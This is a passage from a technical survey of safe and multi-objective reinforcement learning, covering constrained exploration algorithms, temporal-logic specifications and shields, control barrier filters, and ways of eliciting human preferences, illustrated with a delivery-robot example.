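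$$\psi = \frac{0.15 - 0.05}{0.15 - 0} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The robot therefore drives F with probability $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac16$. Even if F's risk were 0.30, the average risk would only reach the limit of 0.05. At F's true risk of 0.20, the average is about 0.033. As the margin of error shrinks, the candidate's share of F falls to a quarter and $\psi$ falls to zero, so the robot ends up with the mixture worth (4, 7).

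CSTRL trains one auxiliary policy per objective, using the same steps and fallback, to learn the best safe values needed for the score. A problem with two objectives therefore takes three runs per round.

### Why every policy is safe

With probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$, the true costs and transition probabilities lie within the margins of error throughout training. The candidate's expected cost is then at most $U_j$, and the fallback probability ensures that

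$$(1-\psi)\,U_j + \psi\, c^0_j \le \tau_j.$$

Li and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs is safe, including the auxiliary ones.

The calculation is simple for the first run, when there are no data. Suppose a run has 10 steps, each costing at most 1, the limit on the total is 2 and the known policy costs 1 on average. The agent has to assume that an untested policy could cost 10, so it runs the known policy with probability

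$$\psi = \frac{10 - 2}{10 - 1} = \frac{8}{9}.$$

Otherwise it acts uniformly at random. Even if random actions had a cost of 10, the expected cost would be $\tfrac89 \times 1 + \tfrac19 \times 10 = 2$.

The final policy's occupancy measure is the average of the occupancy measures of all the main policies. The final policy is safe because the safe occupancy measures form a convex set. Computing this average exactly requires the true transition probabilities, but the agent only has estimates of them. The agent can avoid needing them by storing the main policies and drawing one at random for each run, which gives the same expected rewards and costs.

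A separate theorem bounds how far the final policy's score is from the best safe score. After $T$ rounds, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left((1 + \phi H)\,H^2 \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|^3\,|\mathcal{A}|}{T}} + \frac{H^2 + \mu^2}{\mu T}\right), \qquad \phi = \max_j \left(\frac{H}{\tau_j - c^0_j}\right)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the amount of smoothing in the score and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. For limits on single steps, the $H$ in the definition of $\phi$ becomes 1. The term with $\phi$ comes from the runs spent on the known policy. Step 4 keeps the candidate's lowest plausible cost within the limit, so its highest plausible cost can exceed the limit only by the width of the uncertainty. As the agent gathers data, the uncertainty shrinks and the average of $\psi$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

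### The price of a small margin

In the ten-step example, the known policy has a cost of 1 and the limit is 2, so the margin is 1 and $\phi = (10/1)^2 = 100$. If the policy's cost were 1.5, the margin would halve and $\phi$ would rise to 400. Because the error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, offsetting this fourfold increase takes about 16 times as many rounds. For the delivery robot, $\phi$ is 400 if Route S is the known policy and 625 if Route P is. Route M can't be the known policy because it uses the whole allowance.

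The guarantee on performance is weak for any realistic amount of training. In the ten-step example, scores can differ by at most $H = 10$, so a bound above 10 is uninformative. With 10 states and 4 actions, the bound drops below 10 only after about 400 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The proof supports a tighter bound. One step bounds the fallback probability with the factor $1/(\tau_j - c^0_j)$, which is 1 here, but Li and colleagues then replace it with the larger $\phi$. Keeping the smaller factor would cut the 400 billion rounds to about 50 million, and halving the margin would double the factor instead of quadrupling it. The bound of Liu, Zhou and colleagues for a single reward depends on the margin in the same way. All these figures are worst-case upper bounds, and learning may be much faster in practice. The safety guarantee holds from the first run regardless of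 these figures.

### Exploring once for all preferences

CSTRL has to explore again whenever the owner changes the preference vector. Li and colleagues avoid this with a second algorithm, PF-CSTRL (preference-free CSTRL). While exploring, it ignores the objectives and rewards the agent for visiting states and actions where its estimates of rewards or transitions are most uncertain. The projection and the random fallback work as before, so every exploratory policy is safe with high probability.

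The owner can then state any preference, and the algorithm computes a policy from the recorded data in $K$ planning steps, without further driving. Its score is within

$$\tilde O\!\left(\phi H^4 \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|^4\,|\mathcal{A}|}{T}} + \frac{H}{\sqrt K} + \frac{H^2 + \mu^2}{\mu K}\right)$$

of the best safe score. More planning reduces the terms with $K$, but only more exploration reduces the first term.

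The first term of PF-CSTRL's bound is larger than CSTRL's main term by a factor of $H\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$, or about 32 for 10 steps and 10 states. PF-CSTRL would therefore take about 1,000 times as many rounds to reach the same bound. With two objectives, it needs only one run per round, while CSTRL needs three, so by these bounds PF-CSTRL would need fewer runs in total after roughly 330 different preferences. The true number could be far lower, since neither bound has to be tight.

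### When no safe policy is known

The owner may have a safe policy without knowing its exact cost. The agent can run this policy until it is confident that the average cost is below the limit. In the ten-step example, this takes at most about 14,600 runs if training lasts a million rounds and $\delta$ is 0.05. The agent then uses a cautious estimate of the cost, which leaves at least half of the true margin, so $\phi$ at most quadruples. No policy in this phase breaks the limit, because the agent runs only the safe one.

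If the owner has no safe policy, the agent has to find one, and may violate the limits while it searches. Li and colleagues set two learning algorithms against each other. One puts weight on the constraints that are hardest to meet, and the other looks for policies that lower the weighted cost. When the average cost is far enough below every limit, the agent stops searching and draws at random from the policies it has tried. This random mixture becomes the known safe policy for CSTRL.

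The total violation, in which safe runs don't cancel unsafe ones, then has a bound that doesn't grow with further training. That bound can still be very large. If the safest policy in the ten-step example has a margin of 1, the search could take about 4 million runs, again ignoring constants and logarithms, and the bound on total violation is about 40 million.

An earlier single-reward method by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, applies when the owner knows only the cost of some strictly safe policy. It adds a safety allowance to the estimated cost and shrinks the allowance as the agent learns. The total violation again stays bounded, but their definition lets runs below the limit offset runs above it. They acknowledge that the method violates the limit in early runs.

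### What zero violation still allows

"Zero violation" means that the expected cost stays within the limit, averaged over the world's randomness and the agent's random choice of policy. In the first run of the ten-step example, the agent acts at random with probability 1/9, and if it does, the run may cost up to 10, five times the limit. The delivery robot could meet its limit of 0.05 every day for 1,000 days and still have about 50 collisions. The version with limits on single steps also limits only the average cost.

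The theory covers problems with finitely many states and actions, small enough for the agent to keep a table of estimates. Li and colleagues describe their algorithms as the first sample-efficient ones for several objectives that guarantee every policy they run is safe. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the agent would fall back on the known policy in practice. Its safety guarantee is still stronger than CR-MOPO's, which allows a violation that shrinks only as training continues.

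### Forbidding unsafe states and actions

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) requires every transition to be safe. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a violation, and a state is unsafe if all its actions are. For the delivery robot, this again leaves only S. The constraint is more useful where many actions can't cause harm.

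Earlier methods of this kind assumed either that only actions could be unsafe or that each action had one certain, known result. If states can also be unsafe, an action can be safe now but lead to a state with no safe way to continue. The LSVI-NEW algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step and keeps only actions whose possible next states all appear safe. This restriction could stop the agent from ever finding the best route, so the algorithm also rewards exploring uncertain transitions, including those before and after the current step.

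The agent needs more prior knowledge than in CSTRL. It must know the reward function, one safe set of routes with their safety values, and every state that each action could lead to, though not the probabilities. Shi and colleagues argue that the list of possible next states is essential. If the list wrongly includes an unsafe state, the agent may never try the best action, and if it omits one, the agent may end up there. The transition probabilities and safety values must also be linear functions of known features, so that the agent can generalise to states it hasn't visited.

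The total reward lost during learning grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ runs and is inversely proportional to a safety parameter $\Delta_c$. Shi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any safe algorithm loses at least on the order of $H/\Delta_c^2$. A better algorithm could therefore reduce the total reward lost to safe exploration, but not to zero. Their result covers one reward and deterministic policies, so it doesn't provide a safe Pareto front.

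### Learning on a real car

Tables of estimates are impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. SOOPER can switch to this policy in the middle of a run, while CSTRL chooses only at the start. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, it switches to the cautious policy.

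Suppose the budget is 2 and the run has used 0.8 of it so far, ignoring discounting. The agent may take an action if the pessimistic estimate for the rest of the run is 1.1, for a total of 1.9, but must hand over control if the estimate is 1.3. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the agent's model of the world is uncertain, so the agent hands over control less often as the model improves.

The agent practises in a learned simulation, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from that point. This encourages the agent to find safe behaviour that does better than the cautious policy, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train it without Lagrange multipliers. A bonus for visiting uncertain states widens the range of behaviour that the agent can recognise as safe.

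Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run and the average loss of reward shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every model consistent with the initial data, that the environment's dynamics are smooth, and that the model's error estimates are reliable. In practice, they estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and these estimates are not guaranteed to be reliable.

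On five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had learned under the wrong physics, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training and did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within it. Compliance was judged by averages, usually over 128 runs, which don't show whether individual runs exceeded the limit. SOOPER also met the limit on a pole-balancing task with camera images as input, and on a navigation task where the cautious policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps.

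The most realistic test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car chose an action 60 times a second, with delays in its steering and position measurements. Over five training runs, it ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the average cost limit throughout.

These experiments had only one objective. SOOPER could in principle use weighted sums of several objectives to learn a policy for each preference vector, but the car would have to train again for each vector. Wendl and colleagues leave two harder cases to future work: limits on the probability of reaching particular states, and learning without resets between runs.

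*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents an algorithm for agents that learn from people's judgements instead of a programmed reward. It looks for improvements by testing slightly altered versions of the current policy, so those versions have to be safe too. A logarithmic barrier, like the one in C-MORL, keeps the policies away from the limits, and each update uses at most half of the margin the agent can be confident of. Over $T$ updates, all the policies it tries keep a fixed minimum margin with probability at least $1 - T\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability allowed for each update. Longer training therefore requires a smaller $\delta$. For a total failure probability of 5% over 1,000 updates, $\delta$ must be 0.00005.

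## Can functional requirements be specified formally and every action checked?

Costs and limits restrict how much harm a policy may cause, while functional requirements describe what a system must do, such as visit A before B or always return to charge. A cost that depends only on the current state and action can't express "visit A before B", because visiting B breaks the rule only if the system hasn't visited A yet. Program verification has precise languages for such rules and methods that turn some of them into a check on every action.

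### From a rule to an automaton

The most common of these languages is linear temporal logic (LTL). It combines statements about the current moment, such as $a$ for "the robot is at A", with operators for time. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines the other time operators from X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually $\varphi$") is short for $\mathit{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ ("always $\varphi$") means that "not $\varphi$" never happens.

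| Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|
| $\neg b \;\mathsf{U}\; a$ | Visit A, and stay away from B until then |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charge}$ | Always return to charge, however long the robot runs |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{closed}$ | Never enter the closed road |

Software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state according to what is true at each step. For "visit A, then B", or $(\neg b \;\mathsf{U}\; a) \wedge \mathsf{F}\,b$, four states are enough:

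- $q_0$: the robot has visited neither place. A visit to A leads to $q_1$ and a visit to B leads to $q_\times$.
- $q_1$: the robot has visited A. A visit to B leads to $q_2$.
- $q_2$: the robot has met the requirement, and the automaton stays here.
- $q_\times$: the robot has broken the rule, and the automaton stays here.

A rule such as $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charge}$ is never fulfilled once and for all at a particular step, so it needs a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often.

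The product of the automaton and the decision process is a new decision process whose states pair the robot's location with the automaton's state. With three locations (the depot, A and B), there are 12 pairs, of which the robot can reach nine. In the product, "visit A, then B" is the task of reaching a pair that contains $q_2$, so ordinary methods apply. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) describes the automaton as the memory the task requires, and notes that policies commonly take both parts of the pair as input.

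The automaton's state matters even in this small example. If the robot must return to the depot between stops, a policy based only on location must use the same probabilities there every time. If it chooses A with probability 0.9, the robot obeys the rule in 90% of runs and takes 10 trips on average to reach B. A policy that also uses the automaton's state can send the robot to A and then to B in every run.

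### When the model is known

If the transition probabilities are known, one can compute which combinations of requirements are achievable. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) ask whether some policy satisfies each requirement $\varphi_i$ with probability at least $r_i$. In their smallest example, one action reaches only the first goal, with probability 0.6, another reaches only the second, with probability 0.8, and a third reaches each with probability 0.5. The Pareto curve runs from (0.6, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.8), and choosing at random between the actions reaches the points in between.

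Their method first builds the product of the decision process with one automaton per requirement. For each group of requirements, it finds the states from which some policy can satisfy the whole group with probability one. In those states it adds an action that commits to that group and ends the run. Each requirement then becomes a set of end states $F_i$ to reach, and a linear program does the rest. Its variables $\theta(s,a)$ are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ over a whole run, and they obey the same kind of flow conditions as the occupancy measures at the start. The probability of ending in $F_i$ is the total flow into it,

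$$\sum_{s \in F_i}\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\theta(s',a'),$$

so "at least $r_i$" is one more linear condition. As before, dividing the entries of $\theta$ gives the policy.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the decision process but, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. Even with two goals, the exact Pareto curve can have too many corners to list in polynomial time, so Etessami and colleagues compute an approximation. For each achievable combination, their list includes a point that comes within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of it.

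The resulting policies may need both memory and randomness. In one example, two requirements each call for visiting a different place infinitely often. A policy that lacks either memory or randomness cannot have a nonzero chance of meeting each requirement. A policy can do so if it chooses at random the first time it reaches the fork between the two places and then sticks with that choice.

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) replaces large linear programs, which are slow to solve, with a series of weighted-sum problems. Suppose a policy must reach one goal with probability at least 0.2 and another with probability at least 0.7. With equal weights, the best policy reaches them with probabilities (0.4, 0.6), which is too low for the second goal. The algorithm then picks weights that favour the second goal, and the best policy for those weights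 achieves (0.1, 0.9). Using the first policy in a third of runs and the second in the rest achieves (0.2, 0.8), so the requirement can be met. If no policy's weighted sum had reached the target's, the algorithm would have proved the requirement impossible to meet.

The algorithm handles expected rewards and costs in the same way, so a designer can maximize deliveries subject to a collision limit and a required probability of finishing each order. The final policy picks one of the corner policies at random at the start of each run, so it can achieve a point in the middle of an edge, which weighted sums can't single out.

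On a model of a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, linear programming took 144 seconds and the new method took 0.87. At 181,129 states, linear programming ran out of memory, while the new method took 2.8 seconds. Finding a single best value required at most eight weighted sums. On the largest model, a scheduling problem with nearly 2.5 million states, finding one such value took 66 minutes and computing the whole Pareto curve took 89. A newer computer would be faster than the 2012 desktop used for these tests, but a robot with a camera has far more states than any model of this kind can list.

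Some requirements must hold in every possible run, which is stricter than holding with probability one. A coin tossed forever lands heads at some point with probability one, but endless tails are still possible. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) combines one such requirement with several probability thresholds. Its exponential-time algorithm alternates between computing Pareto curves and deleting states that break the strict requirement. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) treats the environment as another player instead of a source of chance. It computes the Pareto front by passing sets of possible payoffs backwards through the product and keeping only the undominated ones.

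### When the agent has to learn

The automaton also works without a model of the environment, because the agent can update the automaton's state from what it observes. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first model-free method for learning to satisfy this whole class of rules. They turned each rule into the task of reaching a target, which standard algorithms can learn.

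However, the guarantees become weaker, because a rule with "always" in it depends on rare events that are missing from the data. Suppose a route has a 0.0001 chance of collision each day. A robot that drives it for 1,000 days has about a 90% chance of seeing no collision, in which case its data will look the same as data from a perfectly safe route. Over ten years of daily driving, the chance of at least one collision is 31%.

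*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) puts a temporal requirement first and an ordinary reward second, as in lexicographic learning. For example, the robot might be required to always return to charge. It normally collects its delivery reward, but at each step there is a small probability $\beta$ that a switch flips. Every step from then until the robot charges carries a penalty larger than any delivery could offset, so the best policy keeps returning to charge. As $\beta$ shrinks, these interruptions become rare, and the average reward comes as close as desired to the best that the requirement allows.

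In all seven of Kazemi and colleagues' test problems, the learned policies satisfied the requirement with probability one. The average reward was within 0.005 of the optimum in six problems and 0.1 below it in the seventh, though they tuned the settings by hand. They also tested learning in one long run with no resets, for a single requirement, using 200 random combinations of settings per method. On many tasks, two earlier methods based on discounting failed with every combination, while the new method worked with some combinations on every task.

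The method covers only requirements that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "always return to charge", since a robot that hasn't charged yet can still do so later. A designer would need a separate safety mechanism for "never collide", because a single collision violates it.

van Rijn (2023), in *Combining Multi-Objective Planning with Reinforcement Learning to Solve Complex Tasks*, divides the work differently. Reinforcement learning trains a policy for each small subtask, such as crossing a room. A planner then combines these policies, using the product of an automaton and a map of subtasks, and finds the sequences that are Pareto-optimal in cost and probability of success. The method succeeded more often than two competing approaches, at a marginally higher cost. Because the planner works with measured success rates, van Rijn could give 90% confidence that the true success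 probability was within 5% of the calculated one. For cost, the confidence was 84%.

More recent work brings temporal logic into deep reinforcement learning, sometimes by merging the requirements. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the costs of several rules together with fixed weights and sets one limit on the sum. This is simpler than setting a limit for each rule, but it lets a low cost on one rule offset a high cost on another. If two rules have equal weights and limits of 0.05 each, a policy with a cost of 0.10 on the first and zero on the second passes. Because this policy breaks the first rule's original limit, its values may look better than anything on the safe Pareto front.

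*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) enforces the rules throughout training, not only in the final policy. It uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued measurements such as distance and speed. The places the robot must visit can move over time.

### Ranking the requirements

A long list of requirements needs priorities, and a realistic self-driving car has more than 200 requirements, according to *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022). Berducci and Grosu rank safety above reaching the target, and reaching the target above comfort. In their example, a cart balancing a pole has to pass under a hanging obstacle. Keeping the pole upright meets the comfort requirement, but an upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart has to tip the pole, pass underneath and recover without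 dropping it.

Each rank has a different role in training. A safety requirement becomes a cost of 1 when the agent violates it, with a limit on the expected total, and a violation ends the run. The target gives a reward of 1 for each step at which the agent meets it. Comfort enters through an extra signal that speeds up learning. With one target score $r_T$ and one comfort score $r_C$, both between 0 and 1, the signal is the change in

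$$\Psi = r_T + r_T\, r_C$$

from one step to the next, with the later value discounted. Comfort therefore counts for little until the agent is near its target.

Adding such changes doesn't alter which policy is best, because over a whole run they cancel out except for the starting value. Berducci and Grosu present this as an advantage, and it does protect the target from interference. But it also means comfort can't decide between two policies that do equally well on the target. A policy optimal for their reward may therefore be dominated once comfort counts as an objective. A lexicographic order would use comfort to break such ties.

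Their other contribution is a test that each new policy must pass before the agent may use it. The algorithm estimates the new policy's cost from $n$ runs of the old one, giving more weight to runs that the new policy would make more likely. It accepts the new policy if

$$\hat c + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\, t \le \tau$$

for every safety requirement. Here $\hat c$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, and $\tau$ is the limit or the old policy's estimated cost. Suppose the limit is 0.05, the confidence is 95% and the two policies are so similar that the weights hardly matter. With 100 runs, two collisions give an upper bound of 0.043, so the policy passes. Three give 0.058, so it fails.

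The test is unreliable for rare accidents. If no run has a collision, $\hat c$ and $\sigma$ are both zero and the policy passes however few runs there are. A policy with a 13% collision risk would produce 20 clean runs about 6% of the time, which exceeds the 5% error the test is supposed to allow. Berducci and Grosu assume that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable only for large samples. The allowed error also applies to each update separately, so it adds up when training involves many updates.

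A cart-pole experiment compared the method with plain policy-gradient learning. At a well-chosen learning rate, both improved steadily, and the plain method was faster. At a rate ten times higher, the plain method's cost swung wildly, while the other method's cost kept decreasing with only small fluctuations.

### Checking each action

A safety filter doesn't wait for the end of an update. It checks each action as the agent proposes it and replaces those it judges unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues brought one kind, the shield, into reinforcement learning in 2017. A designer builds a shield from the automaton for a "never" rule and a simplified model of the world with finitely many states:

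1. Form the product and mark every state that breaks the rule as bad.
2. Remove every action that has any chance of leading to a bad state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left as bad.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

Etessami and colleagues use almost the same deletion for requirements that must hold with probability one. During operation, the shield looks up the current pair of states and allows only the remaining actions.

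Suppose a robot has six units of charge, each move uses one, and it must never run out away from its charger. The shield lets it go up to three moves away. If a move can sometimes use two units, the robot must always keep two units for each move on the way back. After one move out, it may have only four units left, but it needs at most two to return. Even if the first move used only one unit, a second could leave the robot with three when it may need four to return, so the shield forbids the second move. The range falls from three moves to one, even if the double use happens once in a million moves, because the shield does not account for how likely an outcome is.

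The battery example also shows how to enforce a rule about the future. A shield can't enforce "always return to charge" as written, because no single action violates that formula. A single action can violate "never have less charge than the trip back requires", and enforcing this rule ensures that the robot can always return, without making it return earlier than necessary.

For continuous movement, engineers often use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is zero or positive where the state $x$ is safe and negative elsewhere. If the state changes according to $\dot x = f(x) + G(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, the filter allows only actions with

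$$\nabla h(x)^\top \bigl(f(x) + G(x)u\bigr) \ge -\kappa\, h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition lets $h$ fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero, so it never becomes negative. If the agent proposes $u_0$, the filter finds the nearest allowed action by solving a quadratic program:

$$\min_u \|u - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above.}$$

For example, a vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and can directly set $u$, its speed towards the wall. If $d$ is its distance from the wall and $h = d - 1$, the condition becomes $u \le \kappa(d-1)$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the speed limit is 2 metres per second at 5 metres, 1 at 3 metres and zero at 1 metre. If the agent proposes 1.5 metres per second at 3 metres, the filter reduces it to 1. A vehicle that controls only its acceleration needs a barrier function that also subtracts its braking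 distance.

The choice of $\kappa$ affects performance. When the vehicle drives as fast as the filter allows, it takes 7.4 seconds to go from 5 metres to 1.1 metres at $\kappa = 0.5$, and half as long at $\kappa = 1$. Both settings are safe in this model, so the lower one adds travel time with no safety benefit.

### Does a filter preserve Pareto optimality?

If the filter is added only after training, the resulting policy may not be Pareto-optimal. Suppose the delivery robot's owner allows a risk of at most 0.05 on any day, and the filter replaces the forbidden Route F with Route P. A robot trained without the filter to favour deliveries proposes F every day, so it ends up driving P every day, which yields (3, 5). Driving Route M on 30% of days and Route S on the rest would yield (3.2, 6.5), which is better on both objectives, with no day's risk above 0.05.

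Even if the filter swapped F for M and the result was on the safe front, an owner who cares equally about deliveries and battery would get a score of 4.5, while S scores 5. A barrier filter picks the safe action whose motor commands are closest to those of the original action, regardless of what the owner wants.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent trained with a perfect safety filter never leaves the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever, either during or after training. A perfect filter replaces an action only if it could take the agent out of this set. They also prove that if the learning algorithm converges to the best policy in the filtered environment, that policy and the filter together earn as much reward as the best safe policy.

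The theorem covers one reward, but the reasoning extends to several. A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so each safe policy keeps its values when the filter is on. Any other policy, once filtered, behaves like a safe one. The value vectors achievable with the filter are therefore exactly those of the safe policies, and their Pareto front is the safe Pareto front. The delivery robot learns that choosing F earns only (3, 5), so it has no reason to propose F when M or S is better. The learner still needs a scoring rule that can reach the point on this front that the owner wants.

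This result depends on several conditions:

- The filter must not be too strict. If a cautious filter also banned M, the robot could make at most three deliveries a day instead of six. Barrier filters usually restrict some safe actions too, as the slow approach to the wall showed.
- The rule must apply to single actions. If the owner limits only the average risk, a filter that always bans F rules out the mixture worth (4, 7). The filter would have to keep track of the risk allowance, much as SOOPER tracks its budget.
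- The filter must stay on after training. If it replaces F with M, the two choices look identical during training, so the robot may learn to propose F. Without the filter, it would then drive F.

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. They compared two filters based on reachability analysis. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a cautious fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop.

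Over five random seeds per task, the simulating filter had no violations during training. The neural filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or ordinary learning in which a crash ended the run. Both filtered agents finished with returns at least as high as those of the two baselines. On the circling task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned fastest and had the highest return, perhaps because it wasted less time on crashes. CPO needed many more steps, but its return eventually caught up on the goal task. These tests support the claim about performance, but they don't show a learned Pareto front because each had only one reward.

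### Wrong models and faulty sensors

The simulating filter's perfect record depends on simulations that match the car's actual movements, and a close match is easy to achieve when the car is itself simulated. Computing the safe set exactly is impractical for most robots, since Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous state variables. Their car had more than 40 observed variables, so they had to train neural networks instead.

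An error in the model carries over to the filter. If M's true risk were 0.08 but the model put it at 0.05, the filter would approve M every day and record no violations. Designers can allow for errors of a known size by requiring safety under the worst of them, but as with the robot's battery, this shrinks the set of allowed actions. Oh and colleagues mention earlier methods that start with a wide margin and narrow it as they learn the disturbances from data. However, the theorem requires a filter that stays the same over time, so it doesn't apply if the filter changes during training.

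Sensor error requires a similar margin. If the vehicle near the wall may overestimate its distance by up to 0.5 metres, the filter has to subtract 0.5 from every reading, which lowers the speed limit at a measured 3 metres from 1 to 0.75 metres per second. The barrier condition also assumes that the filter adjusts the speed continuously. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a filter that acts every two seconds or less still keeps the vehicle safe, but one that acts every three seconds would let it drive at 2 metres per second from 5 metres away and hit the wall before the next check.

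An automaton can also make the effect of one wrong reading last. If a camera wrongly reports that the robot has reached A in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report over a 20-step drive is 18%. After a false report, the automaton moves to $q_1$ and stays there, and the robot heads for B without having visited A. Every later action passes the check, because the filter compares it with the recorded history rather than with what the robot did.

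## Who chooses the trade-off and the limits, and how?

People have to state the preferences that training uses to find good policies and write the rules that filters enforce. For the delivery robot, someone has to pick one policy from the safe front and decide that a collision risk of 0.05 a day is acceptable.

### Before, after or during training

The simplest procedure is to state weights before training, so the agent learns a single policy. This needs the least computation, but people rarely know how a weight will affect behaviour. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) gives the example of a passenger with a bad back whose weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for saving money and 0.4 for comfort. At a speed bump, braking scores 1 and accelerating scores 0, so the car brakes. With weights of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.35, the car would accelerate, because accelerating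 scores 0.82 and braking 0.795. Few passengers could tell in advance which set of weights describes them better.

The owner can instead look at a finished front and pick a policy. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) describes a tool of this kind for policymakers weighing infections against economic losses. At each decision point, the tool computes a policy for each of several weights, simulates the policies and displays the likely range of both. The policymakers compare these forecasts and choose the next action.

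Choosing a policy after the front has been computed requires no weights, but a front with many policies or more than three objectives is hard to understand. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) groups policies by their behaviour and objective values, so that people can study a few groups instead of every policy. This worked better than a standard clustering method in four test environments.

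*Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Guo, 2024) presents a method that first trains a rough set of policies with different weights, then alternates between asking a person about the current policies and training further in the direction of the answers. This avoids using computation on parts of the front that nobody wants, but the person has to be available during training. In the 2026 version, the person compares pairs of behaviours, and a simulated four-legged robot learned to run like a dog.

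A few answers can be enough to narrow down the weight. If the robot's owner prefers (4, 7) to both S and M, the weight on deliveries must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, the range in which (4, 7) is the best safe policy. But suppose the owner prefers (5, 5) to both (4, 7) and M. Preferring it to (4, 7) requires a weight above 2/3, and preferring it to M requires a weight below 2/3, so no weighted sum fits this owner.

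### The Bradley–Terry model

Real answers are less consistent, so most methods treat them as partly random. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, in which a person prefers option A to option B with probability

$$\mathbb{P}(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}}.$$

Here $u$ is the person's hidden utility. If $u$ is the robot's equal-weight score, the owner prefers (4, 7), which scores 5.5, to S, which scores 5, with probability 0.62. If all utilities were ten times as large, the probability would be 0.99. When people compare recorded runs, $u$ is usually the sum of an unknown reward over the run, and the learner trains a neural network to estimate that reward by maximizing the probability of the recorded answers.

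The model requires people to prefer one option, even when each is better in some respect. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let them also answer "equal" or "incomparable". Let $\delta_i$ be A's advantage on objective $i$ and $\bar\delta$ the average advantage. Each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score:

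| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A is better | $\tfrac12 \sum_i \delta_i$ |
| B is better | $-\tfrac12 \sum_i \delta_i$ |
| Equal | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma \sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta$ |

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe the person. M makes 4 more deliveries than S but saves 5 fewer units of battery. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the answer "incomparable" has a score of about 6.4 and a probability of 99%. A learner that discards "incomparable" answers loses the information that the objectives conflict here.

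The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a convex training loss, so training can settle on a poor estimate.

### Studies with people

Most experiments use simulated users who answer according to a known reward. With such users, *LEMUR* learned adequate policies from 260 comparisons per user and coped with up to 15% wrong answers. In its test with people, two teachers each compared 200 pairs of short videos in under 30 minutes. One wanted a simulated half-cheetah to run fast and the other wanted calm, low-effort movement, and the method found a gait in between. Both teachers had co-written the paper, so the test shows that the method can work with human answers, but not how well it would work with outsiders.

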